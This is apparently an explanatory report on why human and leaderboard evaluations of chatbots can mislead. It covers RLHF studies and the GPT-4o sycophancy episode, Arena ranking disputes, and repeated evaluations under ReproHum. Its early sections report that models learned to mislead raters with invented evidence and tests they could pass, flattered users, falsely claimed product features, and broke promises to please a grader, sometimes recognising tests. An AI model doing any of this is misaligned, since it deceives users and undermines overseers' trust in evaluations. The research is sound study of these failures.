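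Overoptimisation of a reward model is easier to catch because people who read the outputs can see that they have got worse, whereas people can't see an error that they make themselves. Ouyang and colleagues tested their model with some raters who had supplied no training data. This guards against a model that has learned the quirks of particular contractors, but not against mistakes that both groups of raters make. Measuring those mistakes requires a task where the right answer is known from another source.

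### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge model outputs on two such tasks without seeing the right answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve coding problems. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF and compared people's verdicts before and after training.

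They used two reward models for the questions. One learned from earlier raters' judgements of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they observed people checking programs, who wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

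Thirty-five people hired online had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The sample contained 250 questions for each task.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
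| Questions, earlier raters | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the items that both versions got wrong. Training barely changed how often the models were right, so a human-judged benchmark would have shown clear progress when there was almost none. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

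Between 71% and 90% of individual raters, depending on the reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also spent at least as much time on the trained model's outputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

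The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Their arguments had fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the benchmark's tests but failed the rater's first test.

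The time limit probably matters a lot. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can avoid these mistakes. But Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced votes often come from untrained people who spend about a minute on each one. The models were also small by current standards, and the study leaves open whether more skilled raters would have been misled as often.

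### Judging advice before its outcome is known

People who rate advice often have no facts to check, however long they spend, because the advice hasn't had any consequences yet. Someone may be reassured by a letter about leaving a job but think differently six months later.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with chatbots that help people choose a product, a restaurant or a course. In the shopping task, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three items, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers measured the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation and the value of the resulting choice:

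- buying nothing scores 0
- buying an item that lacks the required feature scores −1
- buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid

A customer who pays $800 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $500 therefore scores 0.625.

When the researchers trained a chatbot on ratings given immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average value of customers' choices fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three options had it.

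In the alternative method, the rater sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement, before giving a rating. Both satisfaction and value rose under this training. The method can help even if the simulated outcomes aren't perfectly accurate. The simulation ignores what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve the outcome by making an item sound better.

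In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the rater, and real customers may be more suspicious or more easily charmed. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with people, in which the chatbot trained with hindsight improved both participants' satisfaction and the value of their choices. A benchmark based on ratings given at the end of a conversation would have ranked the misleading chatbot above its untrained version, while one based on ratings given after the purchase arrived would have reversed the order. Collecting ratings later makes a test slower, and by then the person will often have taken other advice.

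### Models that follow the grader

So far, training has made misleading outputs more common without any sign that the models represent the people who judge them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a model can learn to act on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Ordinary tests can't settle this because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want.

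The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

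They applied this to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also became more likely to side with the grader over users or developers during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. To check the method, the researchers first trained other models to please a known authority, such as users, and confirmed that the method correctly identified that authority on short programming tasks.

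The grader in these experiments is automated, and the o3 run had no safety training, so the results don't show that released models have learned to please human panels. But they show that a test can also fail when its panel uses the same criteria as the training grader, because the panel could give high marks to a model that would behave differently under other criteria. Højmark and colleagues found that models can also recognise some tests of this tendency and choose the answer they expect the evaluator to want.

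### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that users' clicks can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

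Before the release, OpenAI's tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally showed good results, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy specifically. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although their hands-on testing hadn't specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable test and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, April 27, it had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the previous version the next day.

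The user trial was nearly the circular test described above, because it drew partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the update had added to training. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to get them in a trial too, whether or not its advice has improved. OpenAI also said in its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality can't suit them all.

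The expert testers' concerns show that human judgement did not fail altogether. These testers had spent a lot of time with earlier models and knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, so their errors were less likely to match those of a user enjoying a compliment. OpenAI has since said that it will let such qualitative concerns block a release and will test for sycophancy directly. It is unclear how much of the change in the model's behaviour came from the clicks, because OpenAI has not reported results for a version trained without them.

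### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Several of the experiments above trained models on votes from Chatbot Arena, which is also a well-known public test of chatbots. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in early 2026.

Visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models or declare a tie. Arena discards some votes, including those where an answer reveals which model wrote it and those from visitors who seem to vote arbitrarily. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the remaining votes at once. The fitted scores account for each opponent's strength, whereas a simple win rate would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Two models can be ranked against each other even if they have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons connects them.

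The published scores follow the style of chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ 400))

The table applies this formula to some of the text model scores for November 16 to 22, 2026, reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

| Rank | Model | Score | Chance that the top model beats it |
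|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 | 52% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 | 53% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |

The model in 22nd place would beat the leader in about 44 of every 100 votes, counting each tie as half a win. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of each other.

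#### What the intervals cover

Each score comes with an interval. According to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led in early September 2026 with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 from 72,099 votes. When two models are evenly matched, a 1-point change in score shifts the expected win rate by about 0.14 percentage points. Chance variation in 27,189 votes gives a 95% interval of at least ±4 points, close to the published ±5. With 1,000 votes, the interval would be about ±22 points.

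By the same conversion, a 2-point lead amounts to about 0.29% of votes, so the September leader would have lost its lead if roughly 80 of its 27,189 votes had gone to its opponents instead. Establishing a true 2-point difference would take about 116,000 direct votes between the two models. Models this close are best treated as tied, as IT之家 advises.

However many votes it is based on, the interval describes only these visitors and these prompts, so it doesn't account for changes in what visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left the site early keeps a score based on the older prompts. Singh and colleagues also simulated four models while the mix of tasks shifted. Withdrawing one of them halfway through changed the order of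 all four, even though no model's ability had changed. The researchers chose the simulated win rates, including one model that beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on the real site.

### Correcting for length and style

Visitors' votes partly reflect how an answer looks. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, extended the Bradley–Terry model to estimate this effect. In simplified form:

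log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + w × (difference in length) + similar terms for formatting

The fit estimates the weight w and the models' scores together. If longer answers win more often than the scores alone would predict, w is positive. The corrected ranking uses only the scores, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers twice as long and wins 60% of the votes. The uncorrected ranking would put the wordier model 70 points ahead, more than the gap between first and 22nd place in the November table. The correction would attribute those 70 points to length, provided votes on other pairs showed the same effect.

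LMSYS found that the correction changed the ranking, and used this result to explain why GPT-4o-mini had ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emoji count and how positive an answer sounds to the correction.

These corrections are based on observed votes, not on an experiment that changes only the style. A longer answer may be better because it covers something the shorter one omits, in which case the correction takes away credit the model deserves. Arena notes that sentiment may also go together with quality. Correcting for length is therefore partly a decision about what should count as quality. Other corrections are less debatable because they address biases that have nothing to do with whether an answer is good. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May 2026 to count votes from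 comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. Visitors there favoured the model on the left, as well as models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to correct for each bias.

A correction also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. *From Lists to Emojis* describes preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis, which models can exploit to rank higher on Chatbot Arena. A program can count all of these, but unjustified confidence and invented evidence are much harder to count. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities significantly improved the judgements of language models but not those of crowdworkers, so asking hurried people about accuracy directly may not be enough.

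### Private tests and the Llama 4 submission

Developers can also adapt their models to Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model anonymously on the site and published only the score of the version they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic labs.

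Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky versions. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena disputed several of the paper's claims in a public reply. It correctly pointed out that the intervals of the identical copies overlap, as they should, and a 17-point difference is unremarkable with intervals of about ±20. But a company that can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one still benefits from the noise.

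The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to use as evidence, because their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects in its note *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. Arena's own simulation, with identical versions, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

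A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. If the winner then collected another 24,000 votes, the excess would shrink to less than 2 points.

That calculation covers only luck. Companies test versions that really differ, and extra votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the one visitors like most, because later visitors will probably like it too. Arena's note says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if "best" means most popular with visitors, but if a version is popular because it flatters people or presents mistakes convincingly, choosing it has much the same effect as training on visitors' errors.

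Developers can also train their models on conversations they receive from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. The copies' win rates against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly.

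Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. The fall on MMLU is also weak evidence that the copies learned only what Arena rewards, because a model can get better at answering open questions without learning more facts. The experiment shows that training on a site's prompts helps a lot on other prompts from the same site.

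Meta's Llama 4 submission in April 2025 shows how much a leaderboard entry can differ from the released product. Its Maverick model rose to second place, but users found the public version worse than models ranked below it, because Meta had submitted a different version. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, added the public version to the leaderboard, and changed their rules.

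Under Arena's current rules, a company that wants an early score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately, and withdraw any of them. If one of these models later becomes public, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These rules guard against lucky scores and mismatched models, but they still allow companies to choose among versions by popularity. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result, including those of private versions, and to cap the number of versions a company can test at once.

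Both sides have a commercial stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has sold evaluations to model developers since September 2025, and investors valued it at $1.7 billion in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE reported.

### What a preference leaderboard does well

A public vote has advantages that are hard to get in other ways. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits Chatbot Arena with hiding the models' names and drawing on a wide range of user-written prompts. A developer can't memorise the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. The questions also change as people find new uses for chatbots, while a fixed test goes out of date.

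Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that about a fifth of the prompts repeated others in the sample. About 7% of December 2024's prompts appeared again word for word in January. Most questions were still new, and some repetition is realistic because people do ask similar things. A bigger concern is that the questions come from users who lean towards software developers. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

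Visitors vote on answers to their own questions. A visitor who asks for advice about their job knows whether the answer addresses their situation, whereas a contractor has to guess. But visitors are badly placed to check facts, because people often ask questions when they don't know the answer. Their votes are therefore more trustworthy on tone, relevance and clarity than on accuracy.

Arena's votes directly measure which chatbots its visitors like. A company choosing an assistant for casual conversation may only need to know that, if its customers resemble those visitors. The shared-error argument applies when someone treats the votes as evidence of something else, such as accuracy or good advice.

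Arena now also collects other kinds of evidence. In November 2025 it added a ranking based only on expert-level prompts, about 5.5% of the total, though the visitors who write those prompts still judge the answers. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, has to retry, or corrects the model. These signs are closer to Liang and colleagues' hindsight ratings, because users have started to work with the result. In October 2026 Arena added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. A user who believes a false report may well approve of the model's work, so counting these failures requires a check that doesn't depend on the user's approval.

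## What happens when human evaluations are repeated

The most direct way to test how much a result depends on its raters is to have new raters judge the same outputs. ReproHum, a project involving researchers at Dublin City University, the University of Aberdeen and partner labs on four continents, did this for evaluations from 19 published papers. The labs reported their results at ReproNLP, a yearly event for repeating evaluations in natural language processing.

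### Finding experiments to repeat

For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) began with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation. They set aside 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation, those whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors, and those where paying raters would have cost more than about $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. In 59 of the 116, it was unclear how many people had taken part.

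The team then emailed the authors of all 116 papers:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 71 |
| Replied, but could not send the outputs or the rating form | 16 |
| Replied, but the correspondence stalled | 8 |
| Sent the details, but the study was too unlike the others | 1 |
| Sent enough to continue | 20 |

Authors who could not help had usually left the university, often after finishing a degree, and nobody had kept the files. The 20 remaining papers contained 28 experiments, and the team had further questions about all but two. It eventually got full details for 20 experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the 116 papers.

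The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five of them. Some published figures were wrong, and a failed randomisation had left items in a fixed order. One research group had reported equal workloads for raters who had done very different amounts. Another had barred raters who failed an attention check from further work but kept the ratings they had already given. The researchers behind all six experiments had answered emails and still had their files, so the typical published evaluation may well be more flawed.

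### How the labs worked

The labs showed new raters the saved outputs of the original text-generating systems instead of running the systems again, so a difference in results had to come from the raters, the procedure or the analysis. Each experiment covered a single quality, such as fluency, on a single dataset, and two labs were meant to repeat it separately. The labs followed a common protocol for pay, instructions and reporting, and could not contact the original authors or discuss their work with each other.

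In 2023 the organisers tried to match every detail of the original experiments. They later gave this up as infeasible and argued that a sound evaluation should be robust to small differences. When a detail was missing, the project team agreed on a substitute, which both labs used.

### Measuring how close two results are

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out the measures. For single scores, the main one is the small-sample coefficient of variation, written CV*, which expresses the spread of the scores as a percentage of their mean. Yao and colleagues (2022), for example, had raters score the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. Their own system averaged 4.71, while a repeat at the University of Twente gave it 3.85. The calculation has four steps:

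1. Subtract 1 from both scores so that the scale starts at zero. This gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. Find the standard deviation, which for two values is their difference divided by √2, or 0.86 ÷ 1.414 = 0.608. With only two values this tends to be too low, so divide it by the standard correction of 0.798 to get 0.762.
3. Divide by the mean: 0.762 ÷ 3.28 = 0.2324.
4. Multiply by 1 + 1 ÷ (4n), where n is the number of scores. For two scores this factor is 1.125, and the result is 0.2614, or 26.14%.

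With two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, and CV* is 99.7 times the difference between the scores divided by their mean. Its maximum is therefore 199.4, which it reaches whenever one score is zero, whether the other is 1 or 100.

The organisers call values up to about 10 good, values from 10 to about 30 medium, and higher values poor. They based these bands on the repeat evaluations they had collected, so "good" means good relative to other human evaluations.

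CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. In a test by August and colleagues (2022), raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions, and new raters found errors in 57%, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported the share of definitions without errors (84% and 43%), the same judgements would have given a CV* of 64.

The other measures compare whole sets of systems. A correlation shows whether the systems that scored higher in the original also scored higher in the repeat. The share of pairwise ranks kept is the percentage of pairs in which the same system came out ahead both times. Ordering the systems at random would keep half of these ranks on average, so a share of 50% is no better than chance.

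### The 2025 results

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight repeats of six experiments. Two of the six are the readability and error tests. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, raters picked the best and worst of four summaries. In Hosking and Lapata's, raters chose which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning to the source. In Reif and colleagues' experiment, raters scored from 0 to 100 how well a sentence kept its meaning when a system rewrote it in another style. In Gu and colleagues', raters chose the better of two summaries of a long document.

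| Original study | Lab | Raters in the repeat | Mean CV* | Correlation | Ranks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Tianjin | 7 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Heidelberg | 120 | 4.81 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Chicago | 120 | 5.05 | 0.99 | 6 of 6 |
| Yao | Twente | 5 | 25.85 | 0.99 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif | Prague | 6 | 29.86 | 0.32 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu | Dublin | 4 | 43.46 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
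| Gu | Bielefeld | 4 | 23.25 | −1 | 0 of 1 |
| August, both raters find an error | Bucharest | 2 | 58.71 | −0.33 | 1 of 3 |
| August, at least one finds an error | Bucharest | 2 | 39.46 | undefined | 0 of 3 |

A repeated evaluation can reproduce the ranking of systems without reproducing their scores. The Twente raters scored everything 0.57 to 0.94 points lower than Yao and colleagues' raters did, but they ranked the three sources of questions in the same order. Someone choosing between the systems would therefore make the same choice using either panel's scores. But if they required an average readability of at least 4, Yao and colleagues' system would pass with the original raters and fail with the Twente raters.

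The summaries from Gu and colleagues show the opposite. The Bielefeld scores were closer to the original than the Dublin scores, but the ranking flipped in Bielefeld and held in Dublin. The margin in Bielefeld was small. The average ranks imply that raters there preferred one system in 49 of every 100 comparisons and the other in 46, with the rest tied. They also imply ties in about 5% of the original comparisons and 40% of Dublin's, although raters were supposed to give a tie only when the two summaries were identical. This suggests that the labs handled ties differently, which would help explain why Dublin's scores were further from the original.

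In the Reif experiment, one system accounts for most of the disagreement between the original and the Prague results. It fell from first place with 90 points to last with 46, which reversed five of the 15 pairs. Four of the other five systems had originally scored within 1.5 points of each other, so their order was never well established. The Prague lab had to recover the original scores by counting pixels because Reif and colleagues had published only a bar chart.

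The August experiment is the most worrying, because error checking sounds more objective than taste. Two raters judged whether definitions of scientific terms contained errors, and they could look things up online. These are the percentages of definitions with errors:

| System | Both raters, original | Both raters, repeat | At least one, original | At least one, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
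| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

The original raters found large differences between the systems, but the Bucharest raters found almost none. The two raters on a panel disagreed on an average of 20% of definitions in the original and 24% in the repeat (the "at least one" column minus the "both" column). Raters within each panel therefore agreed about equally often, and a researcher who checked only that agreement would have had no warning that another panel would rate the systems so differently.

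### Results across three years

The three yearly reports cover 26 rated qualities. Mean CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for thirteen, and above 30 for five. Some of these figures are based on one repeat and others on two, so they are only roughly comparable.

Two repeats of the same human evaluation can give very different results. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports an earlier repeat of Yao and colleagues' readability test, by a team in Bucharest. Yao and colleagues' system scored 4.52 in that repeat, and mean CV* was 4.79, less than a fifth of the Twente figure. Readers who saw only one of the repeats would have called the scores either good or barely acceptable, depending on which one they saw.

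The highest CV* in the series, 149.72, came from a test that counted redundancies in the output of six systems. Two of the original authors had counted 79 and 41 in the two worst systems, where the new raters counted 156 and 84. The authors had found none in three of the other systems, where the new raters found between 9 and 13. The two sets of counts still had a correlation of 0.99, because both pairs of raters found far more redundancies in the same two systems. The high CV* makes the result look worse than it is for anyone who wants to know which systems produce the most redundancies.

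Rankings can also change when scores barely move. In a test of clarity, six sources of text originally averaged between 4.90 and 5.42 on a 7-point scale. When the test was repeated, CV* was only 3.44, but three of the 15 pairwise rankings did not hold. Belz and colleagues write that they have never seen excellent score agreement together with terrible correlations. That may be because most of the experiments included at least one system that was clearly better or worse than the rest.

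### Why repeats differ

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* that identical experiments can give different results because they sample different raters or items, or because of poor practice. The ReproNLP reports contain examples of both, though it is often hard to tell which cause explains a given difference.

*The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2023) describes a repeated evaluation in which listeners compared a new method for producing synthetic speech with an older one, using two speech systems, FastSpeech and Tacotron. In the original study, 52% preferred the new method with Tacotron and 25% with FastSpeech. When a Zurich lab repeated the study, it found 29% with Tacotron and 50% with FastSpeech. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.001, but it rose to 0.989 when the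 lab swapped the labels of the two speech systems. Somebody had probably mixed up the audio files, but nobody knows who, or which scores belong to which system.

The analysis of the ratings can also be hard to reproduce. In one translation experiment, the original script had a bug. One lab used the original authors' corrected version and another fixed the bug on its own, and the two scripts gave different counts for the original data. The organisers left the experiment out of their comparison. In a test of fact-checking explanations, two labs tried to recalculate the published scores from the original raters' answers, but their results matched neither the paper nor each other.

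Raters can read the same question in different ways because of its wording. Yao and colleagues' form defined readability as correct grammar and clear language, which combines what Belz and Thomson count as three criteria. Comparisons between papers are also affected, because tests that use the same name for a quality do not necessarily measure the same thing (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025, *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*).

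Belz and colleagues also looked for features that the more reproducible experiments had in common. Three stand out:

- **More raters.** With one exception, every test with seven or more raters had a CV* below 23.
- **Simpler judgements.** Seven of the nine tests with a CV* below 11 offered raters three options or fewer, and both of the two worst results came from counting things.
- **Comparisons instead of ratings.** Tests in which raters compared outputs had an average CV* of 16.35, against 23.06 for tests in which they scored each output separately.

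The advantage of comparisons comes partly from how they are scored. When raters must pick a winner and a loser, every point one system gains is a point another loses, so the average score is always zero and a strict panel cannot lower every system's score. In Yao and colleagues' test, by contrast, most of the difference between the panels came from how strict they were overall, and that part would have disappeared if the raters had ranked the outputs. Comparisons remove this variation, which helps in choosing between systems, but they also remove any information about whether the systems are good enough.

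The averages are fragile. The 16.35 figure uses the speech results with the labels swapped, and it would be 18.8 with the labels as the labs recorded them. The features also overlap, since tests with many raters were often run on crowdsourcing sites with simple questions. The project was originally meant to separate these effects with a balanced design, but the experiments are too few and too varied to do so.

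A large panel does not guarantee a stable ranking either. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) had 206 people compare summaries of basketball games written by four computer systems and by people. The summaries from a simple template came last for grammar, coherence and conciseness. They came last again in a Chicago repeat with 262 raters, but first on all three in a repeat at Tilburg University. Mean CV* was only 20 to 22 because it averages the template with sources whose scores changed less.

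### Using models to settle disagreements

When one repeat supports the original evaluation and another contradicts it, a third could help settle the matter, but it would require another experiment. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tried using language models instead, which is cheaper. They gave the raters' instructions to groups of models, one model for each human rater, and checked which panel's results the models' judgements agreed with. They did this for the basketball summaries, summaries of meetings and the fact-checking explanations. In nearly every comparison, the models' judgements agreed with the original and the repeat that supported it. The pattern was less clear for the grammar of the basketball summaries.

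The meeting summaries look like the strongest case. Scores from nine groups of models correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores and at about zero with those from a Bielefeld lab. Huidrom and Belz suspect a coding error in Bielefeld that separated the scores from their summaries.

But people wrote one of the seven sets of summaries, and theirs were far better than the rest. Without the human summaries, the correlation between the original and the supporting repeat from Prague is still 0.88, but the models' correlations with the original fall to between 0.21 and 0.57. The models were therefore good at rating the human summaries above the others, but much worse at ranking the six systems, which was the purpose of the experiment.

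The agreement among the nine groups adds little evidence because they are different combinations of the same six models, and any two groups share at least two of their four members. The argument also depends on the model judges making different mistakes from each other and from the panels they side with. If three judges each have a 20% chance of backing the wrong panel and their mistakes are independent, all three will do so less than 1% of the time. If they share one weakness, it could happen 20% of the time. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) warns of systematic biases and of data leakage, where a model has already seen the test material during training.

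Belz and colleagues applied the method to three of the 2025 experiments. For the scientific definitions, the models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of the three systems' output, much closer to the original results than to the Bucharest repeat. For the style rewriting, the models matched 10 of 15 ranks from the original and 9 of 15 from the repeat, too small a difference to favor either. For the summaries of long documents, Belz and colleagues count the check as a success because the models ranked the two systems in the same order as the original and Dublin, and Bielefeld had the opposite order. But with only two systems, any result except a tie would have matched one order or the other, and the models separated the systems by only 0.02 of a rank.

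Even a clear result would not explain why a panel disagreed. Belz and colleagues say that an outvoted repeat isn't necessarily flawed, because its raters may be an unusual sample. The raters may also represent a different group of readers. For example, crowdworkers and models that rate literal translations higher could outvote a panel of professional translators, and the vote would show only which preference was more common.

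The majority can also disagree with the original evaluation. In a 2021 fluency test, two repeats correlated at 0.75 with each other, but at −0.36 and 0.07 with the original. With only one repeat, there would have been no majority.

The checks are more useful for finding mistakes than for choosing a winner. A suspicious pattern gives researchers a reason to look at the raw data, and sometimes they can test an explanation on the published scores. Huidrom and Belz suggest that the Tilburg analysis may have reversed the sign of every score. Undoing such a reversal would raise the correlation with the original only to between 0.42 and 0.62. It would also rank one system first on all three qualities, although the original never placed that system higher than joint third. A simple sign error therefore does not explain the result well. In the speech experiment, by contrast, swapping the labels restored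 an almost perfect match.

### How far the results apply to current models

The systems in these experiments date from 2018 to 2022. Many were small programs built for one task, and their output often had obvious faults. Raters today compare long answers from general-purpose models that rarely make grammatical mistakes.

Panels should still differ in strictness when they judge current models, because those differences come from the raters. Rankings are likely to be less stable when the models are close in quality. Suppose each study estimates the gap between two systems with some random error. If the true gap is twice the standard error, two studies will agree on the winner about 96% of the time. If it is half the standard error, they will agree only 57% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The older experiments usually included a system that was clearly not the best. The leading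 models on Arena are only a few points apart, so a panel of the size used in most of the older experiments would often fail to reproduce the order of those models.

More ratings reduce random error, and Arena collects tens of thousands of votes per model, compared with a few hundred judgements in a typical ReproHum experiment. But more ratings do not help when the panels differ, as the two panels that checked scientific definitions may have. That experiment is probably the closest to current practice, since raters now often have to check facts in fluent text. Because it is a single experiment with two raters per panel, it is a reason for concern but cannot be used to estimate how often such checks fail.

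Reporting may not have improved much. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), an analysis of recent human evaluations of generated text, notes that authors fill in reproducibility checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check them, so important details still go unreported. Repeating an evaluation of a current system can also take more material. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) lists prompts, the settings of any model judge, copies of retrieved documents and records of intermediate steps. Saved outputs matter even more than before because a company can withdraw a model at any time. If it does, another lab can still repeat the human part of the evaluation with the saved outputs and the rating form.

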